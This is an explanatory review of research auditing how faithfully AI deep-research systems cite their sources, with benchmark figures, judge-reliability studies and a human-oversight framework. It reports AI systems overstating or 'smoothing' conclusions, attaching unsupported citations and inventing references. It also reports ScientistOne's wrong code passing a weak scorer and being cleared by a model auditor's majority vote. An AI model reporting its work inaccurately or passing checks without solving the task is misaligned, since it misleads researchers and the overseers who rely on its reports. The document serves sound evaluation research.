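On the 100 computer science questions, Scholar QA scored 48.1 on citations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the answers, and OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 25.9. In the OpenScholar preprint, the GPT-4o version had scored 39.5 on the same questions. The two teams ran OpenScholar separately and used different judges, so citation scores from different papers are hard to compare. Scholar QA's citation score was higher, at 52.1, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the Scholar QA team preferred the newer model's answers in 17 of 18 blind comparisons and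 chose it for the public version.

Users can rate a whole report or a single section. In the first nine weeks they asked about 30,200 questions and left 2,433 ratings, 85% of them positive. Singh and colleagues read the 383 neutral or negative comments and found that incorrect or missing references were the second most common complaint, after requests for more detail. Ai2 has since released logs of more than 200,000 queries, and Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyse them in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*.

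### The papers that Asta cites

A researcher who repeats a question in Asta may get a different set of references. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) asked Asta ten questions about the study of science, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact, and repeated them four days later. The reports averaged 26 references in the first round and 27 in the second, with about 74 in-text citations in both.

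The overlap between rounds varied widely. For a question about approaches to research evaluation, 21 of the 22 references in the first report appeared again in the second. For a question about whether open access increases a paper's citations, only 13 of 38 did. A researcher who treats one report as a search of the literature will miss papers that a second run would have found, though this variation doesn't make any single citation wrong.

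Half of the reports in the first round cited more papers than Asta had listed as relevant during its search. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suspect an additional selection process that users can't see. Part of the difference may be explained by a documented feature of Scholar QA that lets it use the abstract of a paper mentioned in a quote and cite that paper too. This can lead readers to the original source, but the model may have seen only the abstract and another author's description. If that author had misread the paper, as many did with the opioid letter, the model could easily repeat the mistake and cite the original for it.

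About 30% of the references came from arXiv and the journals *Scientometrics* and *PLoS ONE*. *Scientometrics* is an obvious source for these questions, but arXiv and *PLoS ONE* also lead in Ai2's public data on 113,000 Asta queries. Asta can search the full text of about 12 million open-access papers, but only the abstracts of most others, so a paywalled paper has fewer passages that could match a question, however good its evidence.

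Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa didn't check whether the references were genuine or supported the claims, and ten questions from one field can't represent all of Asta's uses. Asta has also changed since they collected their data in autumn 2025. In October 2026 Ai2 released AstaBrief, an open eight-billion-parameter model that writes cited reports in Asta, and its references may vary more or less than those in the study.

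## Audits of the citations in deep-research reports

Counting the papers that a report cites, as Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa did for Asta, is much quicker than opening them to check the claims. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5's deep-research mode averaged 142 statements per report and 1.4 citations per statement in August 2025. At five minutes per citation, checking an average report would take more than 16 hours. Auditors therefore use software to fetch the cited pages and a model judge to compare them with the claims.

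### Three tests for 14 models

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published an audit of this kind in May 2026. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on questions from two benchmarks.

An ordinary program called a parser reads each report's formatting to find the links, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. It doesn't use a language model, so it produces the same pairs every time. Each pair then goes through three tests:

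1. **Link works.** Software fetches the page and checks that it returns content.
2. **Relevant content.** A model judge decides whether the page is on the claim's topic.
3. **Fact check.** The judge decides whether the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates.

The leading models' citations often passed the first two tests but failed the third, as did many citations of the opioid letter. The table shows seven of these models.

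| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's citations nearly always led to a working page on the right topic, but fewer than half of the pages passed the fact check. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Three open models produced cited reports for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

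### How the method affects the scores

The judge gives a score of 0 whether the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain, so a failed fact check doesn't mean that the claim is false.

Some failures may also have occurred because the judge didn't read the whole page. For the relevance test, the software cuts each page off after 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't say whether the fact check used the same limit. If it did, a correct figure from page 12 of a government report would fail. This could explain part of the gap between the two tests, because the opening of a page usually shows its topic but may not contain the number a report cites.

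The parser's rule for matching sentences with citations also affects the results. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a passage says, in three sentences, that opioid prescribing rose in the 1990s, that many doctors thought addiction was rare, and that a 1980 letter had reported four cases among 11,882 hospital patients. If the passage cites the letter only at the end, the parser creates three pairs, and two of them fail. The ALCE measures would give the citation full precision and mark the passage down for two uncited sentences instead. The parser's rule fits the way many people write, but it penalises models that cite once per paragraph more than models that cite after every sentence. Some of the differences between models could therefore come from citation style.

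The judge also makes errors. The team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but people are unreliable at this task too. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts who checked claims in their own fields were right only 60.8% of the time. Model judges may also be too generous. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims, and in 85% of their disagreements with that study's judge, the judge had rated a claim fully supported when they had not. A lenient judge would raise the scores in the table, while truncation and the parser's rule would lower them, so the true rate of support could be somewhat higher or lower than the audit found.

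The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. The rates at which models produced a cited report (83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% and so on) are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model better than 130.

### What happens when an agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues also tested two models with seven different limits on how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make before writing.

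| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, fact check | Claude Opus 4.6, fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores on the other two tests stayed above 92% throughout. Fact-check scores fell by an average of 42 percentage points (written as "42%" in the paper), with drops of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

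The team attributes the drop to information overload, arguing that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. A report based on two searches probably makes fewer and simpler claims than one based on 150, and simple claims are easier to support. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to compare the same claims at every search depth.

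Each row's scores may also be based on few citations. The paper doesn't give the counts, but the scores for Opus 4.6 at 50 calls (98.0% for links and 61.2% for facts) are consistent with 48 and 30 citations out of 49. In samples of that size, a difference of 10 points between rows could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's overall drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

*MagTrace* (2026), a study of how well AI systems report findings on magnetic materials, found instead that citation scores rose with more searching. It scores citations from 0 to 1 on whether the cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. A model without search scored 0.425, a model with one search scored 0.812, and a full agent scored 0.867. However, the abstracts of cited papers contradicted the claim slightly more often for the full agent (7%) than for the single search (5%). The result shows that extra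 searching need not make citations worse, but it doesn't refute the drop in long reports, because the questions were narrow and factual and the judge read only abstracts.

Short answers can also contain claims that their citations don't support. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, lacked support in the cited sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an older test in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked such support.

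### Supported sentences and one-sided answers

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine commercial search and deep-research services and had a model judge compare every statement with every source the service listed. The judge found that 79% of citations supported their statements for GPT-5's deep-research mode and 72% for You.com's. The paper gives two figures for Gemini's deep-research mode, 50% in its table and 40% in its text. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

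The team worded 168 of the questions to favour one side of a debate that has serious arguments on both sides, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5's deep-research mode gave no statement from the other side in 55% of its answers to these questions, and Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode gave none in 95%.

An answer like that could pass a citation check on every sentence and still misrepresent the evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing when it happens in a report's conclusions. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. The three researchers released SmoothScore, their method for measuring smoothing, from New York University in October 2026.

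### SmoothScore, step by step

One of the test questions asks about two ways to build a model that handles both pictures and text. The first turns a picture into a string of tokens, which the model predicts one after another as it does with words. The second, diffusion, starts from visual noise and refines it into a picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that for a single general-purpose model, tokens look more promising. SmoothScore assesses that conclusion in five steps:

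1. **Extract the conclusions.** A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with all their hedges and conditions. Luna's preference for tokens is one of them.
2. **Search the cited documents twice.** A "support agent" reads each document for evidence in favour of the claim, and a "skeptic agent" reads it for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. Both find something in the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. Emu3 beat SDXL, a diffusion model, when people judged the pictures, but it scored lower than SDXL on an automatic benchmark.
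3. **List the aspects of the claim.** The model proposes aspects that the evidence covers, such as "performance and efficiency", and merges duplicates from different documents.
4. **Sort the evidence by aspect.** The two Emu3 results go under the same aspect, although they point in opposite directions.
5. **Score the claim.** A judge reads the sorted evidence and decides how much the claim would have to change to represent it fairly.

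The scores run from 1 to 5:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or level of confidence |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Luna's claim scored 4. The judge accepted that the token method works and is improving fast, but several cited studies found that diffusion or hybrid models scaled better or needed less computing power. A citation to the Emu3 paper could still have passed an ordinary check, because that paper reports outperforming SDXL.

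The judge has to weigh the evidence rather than count it. For a claim that reinforcement learning would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models, the two agents found 61 items in favour and 77 against, but the claim still scored 2. Most of the objections concerned cost or tasks where the method works poorly, and a method can have those limits and still become mainstream.

SmoothScore covers only the documents that the report cites. If a report cited only the 1980 letter on opioids, SmoothScore would miss the 148 later studies of patients with chronic pain. A system that cites few sources therefore has fewer opportunities to contradict itself. This might make Luna look better than it is, since it cites about nine documents per report on the largest set of questions, compared with 39 for Gemini Deep Research. Systems that cite more documents tend to smooth more. Within a single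 system, though, the number of documents had almost no correlation with smoothing on average (0.03), so it probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on 125 research questions from four benchmarks. The table gives results for the largest benchmark, which has 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages that it opened |
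|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | not available |

QUEST, like DR Tulu, is an open research agent. The GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search. Across all four benchmarks, mean scores ranged from 1.66 for Luna to 3.27 for Gemini. Faulty conclusions usually needed a narrower scope or less confidence, and completely wrong conclusions were rare.

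Some of the smoothed claims extended a result beyond the setting where researchers had shown it. Others combined separate findings into a conclusion that no study had tested. One report claimed that three techniques for reducing a model's running costs would together prevent large increases in delay, although its sources had examined each technique separately. Many overstated certainty with words such as "definitively proves".

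Two members of the team scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. Scores from the judge, GPT-5, matched one member's nearly as often (56% exactly and 93% within one point). But of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, that member scored only 62% that high, so many of the flagged claims are borderline.

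The 73 claims came from only three systems. All the scorers ranked Luna best and Gemini worst, but the gap between the two was 1.33 points in the GPT-5 judge's scores and 0.75 in the annotator's. Bias toward another OpenAI model probably doesn't explain GPT-5's wider gap, because judges from Google and Anthropic scored Luna and Gemini about 1.5 points apart. The order of the systems seems more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

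### Pages cited but never opened

The last column of the table suggests one cause of smoothing. Luna wrote mostly from search snippets, whose median length was 585 characters, about a short paragraph. In 45 of its 65 reports, it opened none of the pages it cited. A snippet may contain a paper's main result but omit the section on when the result fails.

The figures for the Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns. Outsiders can't tell how much of a page the model received before deciding whether to fetch it. DR Tulu opened 5 of the 1,082 pages it cited. Its training rewarded it for citing passages it had retrieved, which it could do without opening a page.

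Opening the cited pages isn't enough to prevent smoothing either. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions. A smaller model reads each page and returns only an extract about whatever QUEST was looking for, so when an agent asks for evidence of a benefit, the extract may leave out evidence of its limits.

To test whether reading the sources helps, Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited and had them rewrite their reports on 61 of the questions without web search. In some conditions, the researchers also told the models to state the setting of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into stronger conclusions, and say when the sources don't support a conclusion. The table shows the share of claims scoring 3 or more.

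| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone had much effect for Luna, but together they removed more than half of the smoothing in both models. The instructions closely match the judge's criteria, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring the text to those criteria. Still, the rewritten conclusions are often more useful. In a report on how hospitals could train a shared model without pooling patient records, both versions of Luna's conclusion recommended a combination of privacy techniques. The version written with the documents and instructions added that the sources don't support the claim that this combination removes the technical or legal barriers, and its score improved from 3 to 1.

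The evidence that SmoothScore collects can also help repair a report. When Sonnet 5 revised its reports using that evidence, their quality score on an expert-written rubric rose by 12 points, from 64.4. Giving it the full documents instead raised the score by 9.7 points and took about five times as much text. Revising without new material raised it by only 1.1 points. A researcher could use the same list of supporting and limiting passages to check a conclusion without reading every source in full.

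### Where errors enter the pipeline

Most deep-research systems divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own task. A searcher finds and condenses web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open systems in August to find out which agents introduce the errors. They compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

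- **Hallucination.** Nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence. One researcher agent invented commands for scheduling a Google cloud service and cited the real documentation, which doesn't contain them.
- **Uncited input.** The agent relied on material that arrived without a citation.
- **Uncited output.** The agent dropped a citation. An orchestrator paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and left out the link to the letter.
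- **Insufficient citations.** The agent kept some of the citations but not all that the sentence needs. One sentence said that an accounting firm would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual income, but the press release it cited gives only the first figure.

The systems were Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. The team sampled up to ten sentences from each agent's work on each of 20 questions. The table shows the share of these sentences that contained an error.

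| Agent's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (drafts the report) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few errors when they condensed one document at a time. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a search together and had a far higher error rate than the other two searchers. The choice of model may also have mattered. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as its researcher. Hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's errors and 31% of the orchestrator's. TrajectoryKit used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage and hallucinated at all of them. Hirsch and colleagues didn't swap models within a system, so they can't separate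 the effect of the model from that of the task.

They then traced the errors in the finished reports to their source. In AI-Q, 84.7% originated with the orchestrator, although the researcher made errors more than twice as often. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the researcher's notes. Another is that the method works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent that made an error. If both agents made mistakes in the same claim, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. It does the same when the orchestrator uses a note that the researcher failed to cite.

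About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations rather than invented content. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes by their code numbers, which mean nothing to a reader. These faults are easier to repair than hallucinations because the supporting source is often in the system's records.

Errors that start earlier are harder to catch. In one report on space policy, AI-Q's search tool stated that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases. None of the pages it had retrieved contained that commitment. The researcher agent copied the statement and the links into its notes, and the orchestrator summarised the notes accurately. The reader therefore received an unsupported claim with links to real news articles. A checker that compared the report with the researcher agent's notes would have approved the claim.

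The team tried two simple repairs on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets copied from the sources, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors on recall are around four points, so the gain of about five points is less certain than the paper suggests. The study's judge, GPT-5 mini, chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

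### Audits of newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several generations of models since Onweller and colleagues ran their tests. Later studies suggest that agents now rarely invent sources but still make many mistakes in using them. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026) tested whether research agents could find up to 20 articles on how a heart-muscle protein binds calcium and extract the measurements. In five runs each, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited no invented papers. But only 37% of the values GPT-5.5 extracted and 40% of those Opus 4.8 extracted matched the reference data. Even the best agent missed about half of the articles experts had selected. These figures aren't comparable with the fact-check scores, because copying several measurements from a technical paper is harder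 than supporting an ordinary sentence.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, covers the newest systems. A model judge scored 360 reports on five qualities, including Evidence, which covers the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims. Out of 100, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Kimi K3 scored 77, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. An earlier version of Gemini Deep Research also had the worst SmoothScore results, which came from a different judge.

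The judge scores the report as a whole against a list of criteria, and the software opens cited pages only for claims that could affect its verdict, so an Evidence score of 86 doesn't mean that 86% of the citations are sound. When people compared 80 pairs of reports, the judge's verdicts matched their overall preferences in 86% of cases but their views of the evidence in only 59%, the lowest agreement for any of the five qualities. As of December 2026, no audit of GPT-6 that opens every cited page seems to have been published.

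## Using models to check citations

Audits of AI reports and tools that check references both rely on model judges. How much of a researcher's checking a judge can take over depends on how often it accepts bad citations and rejects good ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates for eight models. The study used the parser and the relevance and fact-check tests from Onweller and colleagues' audit, and both teams work at PricewaterhouseCoopers.

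### Eight judges and one report

The benchmark is a single long report on 25 topics, including Amtrak and Antarctic penguins. The team generated overviews with sources, then altered about 60% of the claims by changing dates, swapping causes and effects, or citing real pages on the wrong topic. In one altered claim, a Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite sum. A good judge would mark that citation as relevant to the claim but not supporting it.

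The parser found 624 pairs of claims and citations. Six models labelled each pair, and a human reviewer checked all the labels and settled the disagreements. Only 115 pairs had a final label of "supported". The error counts below follow from that split and the scores that Leung and colleagues report for factual support. Costs are per decision, relative to the cheapest model.

| Judge | Relative cost | Cohen's kappa | Bad citations accepted (of 509) | Good citations rejected (of 115) |
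|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.70 | 15 (3%) | 37 (32%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.68 | 13 (3%) | 42 (37%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.65 | 49 (10%) | 22 (19%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.65 | 25 (5%) | 38 (33%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.63 | 53 (10%) | 23 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.62 | 10 (2%) | 52 (45%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.59 | 12 (2%) | 54 (47%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.58 | 71 (14%) | 21 (18%) |

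Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels on 92% of pairs, but a judge that rejected every pair would have agreed on 82%, which kappa takes into account. More expensive models were little more accurate. The confidence intervals for the models' F1 scores on factual support all overlap, and GPT-5-mini did best on relevance at about a twenty-third of Opus's cost. The models differ more in strictness than in overall accuracy. They rejected about 86% of even the subtlest alterations, and their main error was rejecting good citations.

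These rates come from one constructed document, and its labels have weaknesses. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini were among the six models that proposed the labels, so a mistake that all six made and the reviewer missed would be scored as correct. About 250 claims were unaltered, but at most 115 of them could have passed. Either the original overviews already cited poorly, or the fetched text often lacked the relevant fact, in which case some labels are too strict.

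The false-alarm rates can't apply to every report either. A judge that rejects 32% of good citations would pass at most about 68% of the citations in a sound report, but in the firm's earlier audit, the judge passed 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations.

### A report with 200 citations

If a report has 200 citations and 20 of them are bad, then at Opus 4.6's rates the judge would wrongly reject about 58 good citations (180 × 37/115) and correctly reject about 19.4 bad ones (20 × 494/509). A person would have about 77 warnings to check, and 0.6 bad citations would get through on average.

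*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of rates, based on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. These rates appear in the last three rows below. AttrScore-3B is a small model trained to judge attribution, and DeBERTa-NLI is a small entailment model.

| Checker | False alarms | Bad citations caught | Bad citations missed | Warnings to check |
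|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33 | 17.2 | 2.8 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 116 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 135 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 154 |
| AttrScore-3B | 18 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 29 |

At five minutes per citation, checking all 200 would take nearly 17 hours. Checking only the citations with warnings from Opus would take about six and a half hours, and the 123 without warnings would probably contain at most one bad citation. Checking only those with warnings from AttrScore would take under two and a half hours but leave nine bad citations in the report. AttrScore could be the better choice if the report is background reading, and Opus if it is a clinical guideline.

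Three of every four warnings from Opus would be false. If the report had only two bad citations, Opus would still produce about 66 warnings, 64 of them false. A more accurate writer therefore barely reduces the number of warnings but makes each one less likely to be right, so people have more reason to dismiss them unread.

### Different checkers flag different citations

In real reports, nobody knows in advance which citations are bad. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers, written by open models either with the published prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2 or without retrieval. The share of citations that failed ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers mostly agreed on which citations were supported, but 60–80% of the citations flagged by one passed another. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, found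 a similar split. One checker flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims, another flagged 11.0%, and both flagged only 8.7%.

How closely models agree with humans on citations varies even within law. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a model judge and a legal expert agreed closely on citations in Chinese legal reports, with a kappa of 0.82. In *GANDR* (2026), a checker for legal answers chose among four labels and matched human annotators only 45.8% of the time. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

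Goo and colleagues propose setting a checker's strictness with known examples. The checker gives each citation a score from 0 to 1. The user collects *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, sorts them by score from low to high, and uses the score at position *k* as the threshold:

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the share of bad citations the user is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, *k* is 90, so the checker flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest example. If a new bad citation is like the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, so the checker has a 90% chance of catching it.

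The method worked as long as the new citations resembled the examples used to set its threshold. Those examples were unrelated passages from the right paper, which are easy to reject. When the team applied the same threshold to passages that were on topic but didn't support the claim, the method caught 37% of them instead of 90%. The miscited opioid letter is an example of this harder case. Setting the threshold with harder examples brings the rate back to 90% but produces more warnings.

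A checker also needs the text of the source. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that confirms each reference exists, downloads the cited paper, finds the relevant passage and gives a verdict with an explanation. The tool could download the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, with rates of 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. At the biomedical rate, about 130 of a review's 200 citations would go unchecked. If 20 of the 200 were bad and evenly spread, 13 of those would be among the unchecked ones. A research assistant that stores the passages it used doesn't have this problem.

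On eight real manuscripts, RefVerifier gave the same verdict as a human annotator for 71% of 145 citations. Most of the disagreements were false alarms, as in the constructed report. Of 118 citations that the annotator considered supported, the tool rated 25 only partly supported. The manuscripts contained few bad citations, so this test provides little evidence about missed errors. Checking a typical manuscript took 11 minutes. The 11 experienced reviewers who tried the tool said they would recheck a "not supported" verdict and were cautious about accepting a "supported" one without checking it themselves.

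### ScientistOne's chain of evidence

A checker can also be part of the system that writes the text. OpenScholar checks its own citations before it returns an answer. ScientistOne, an autonomous research system from Google (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), checks every claim in the papers it writes and requires each one to lead through recorded steps to a source. A citation needs a real paper whose content fits the description, a number needs a recorded result, a description of a method needs matching code, and a conclusion needs other claims that support it.

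The system builds this chain as it works:

1. It starts from two to four papers, follows their citations through Semantic Scholar, and reads up to 100 papers in full. Its references come from the database, not from the model's memory.
2. It develops and tests solutions to the research problem and logs the scores.
3. It outlines the paper and tags each factual statement with its evidence, such as a line in the log or a reference. A program checks that the tagged records exist and that the main score is right. A model looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and the system revises the outline.
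4. It writes the paper from the outline, and a claim verifier checks the result. The verifier compares numbers with the log, allowing small differences, and looks for overlap between descriptions of methods and the log. For citations, a model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim.
5. It deletes claims without a source and rewrites those that failed. A draft with a serious unresolved problem can't become the final paper.

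The citation check is the weakest of these. ScientistOne has read many of the papers in full, but the verifier checks each citation against only the abstract, which may omit a limit on the finding or the detail needed to support the claim.

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems on five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers. Each system wrote 15 papers. An audit of the papers reran the code, checked for violations of the task rules, searched for every reference, and compared each paper's description of its method with the code.

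| System | Reported score reproduced | Broke task rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

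ScientistOne did best or tied for best on every check. AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit for these tasks, which explains most of its rule-breaking and some of the mismatches with its code.

The audit tested whether the references exist, not whether they support the claims, so it provides no evidence that ScientistOne's citation check works. ScientistOne had no invented references, but neither did AI Scientist-v2, which lacks that check, so the result can't be credited to it. Both systems take their references from a database. The audit also compares complete systems, so it can't show how much the claim verifier contributed to the other results.

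Google's Gemini models wrote all 75 papers and did most of the auditing. Human reviewers confirmed the reported failures on the first three checks, but nobody measured how many failures the audit missed. It missed at least one in ScientistOne's own work. The task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster, but ScientistOne's code moved values into the wrong columns. The scoring program compared only row and character counts, so it gave the result a good score. Only one of the model judge's five runs flagged the paper, so the majority vote cleared it.

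Outsiders could find such problems if they had the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

### What a passed check certifies

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) made an argument in November, in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, that fits the table task. Every check, they write, involves a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author states, and the artefact is what the tool examines, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. A reliable tool gives a correct verdict on the artefact, but it can't determine whether the artefact represents the claim. ScientistOne's score was reproducible, so the verdict was correct. The claim was that a program solved the problem, and the artefact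 was the program that earned the score.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the version that a computer had checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and found that the two don't match. The Lean proof can still be valid, but it doesn't certify the argument in the manuscript. They also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean.

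The same problem affects citations. A checker judges the claim that software extracted from the manuscript against the text that software fetched, not the manuscript's own sentence. Suppose the sentence is "Addiction is rare in patients who take opioids at home for chronic pain", and the software shortens it to "Addiction is rare in patients who take opioids". The checker could reasonably accept the 1980 letter as support for the short version, and the researcher would see a tick beside the long one. In *GANDR*, the software that splits an answer into claims can also drop some of them, so the checker never receives them. Reviewers who used RefVerifier reported that it sometimes got only the public first pages of a paywalled paper and returned "not supported" instead of flagging that it couldn't read the source.

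Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person has to stay involved, but the theorem only weakly supports this. It rules out a program that succeeds on every possible text, but it doesn't measure how often programs fail on ordinary sentences, and people misread texts too. Their better argument is that some sentences have two reasonable readings, and only the person responsible for the claim can say which one they mean. When a model wrote the sentence, nobody has meant anything by it yet, so the researcher has to decide which reading they are willing to take responsibility for.

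### Four decisions for a person

In their framework, software does the checking, and a person decides at four points:

1. **Before the checks,** the person states the claims, what would count as success, and any reading that matters.
2. **After the tools have run,** the person reviews how the software interpreted each claim.
3. **After an audit of the checks,** the person deals with each mismatch between claim and artefact. They can order a new check, accept the mismatch with a label, change the claim openly, or record that the check failed.
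4. **At the end,** the person accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and confirms the record of who contributed what.

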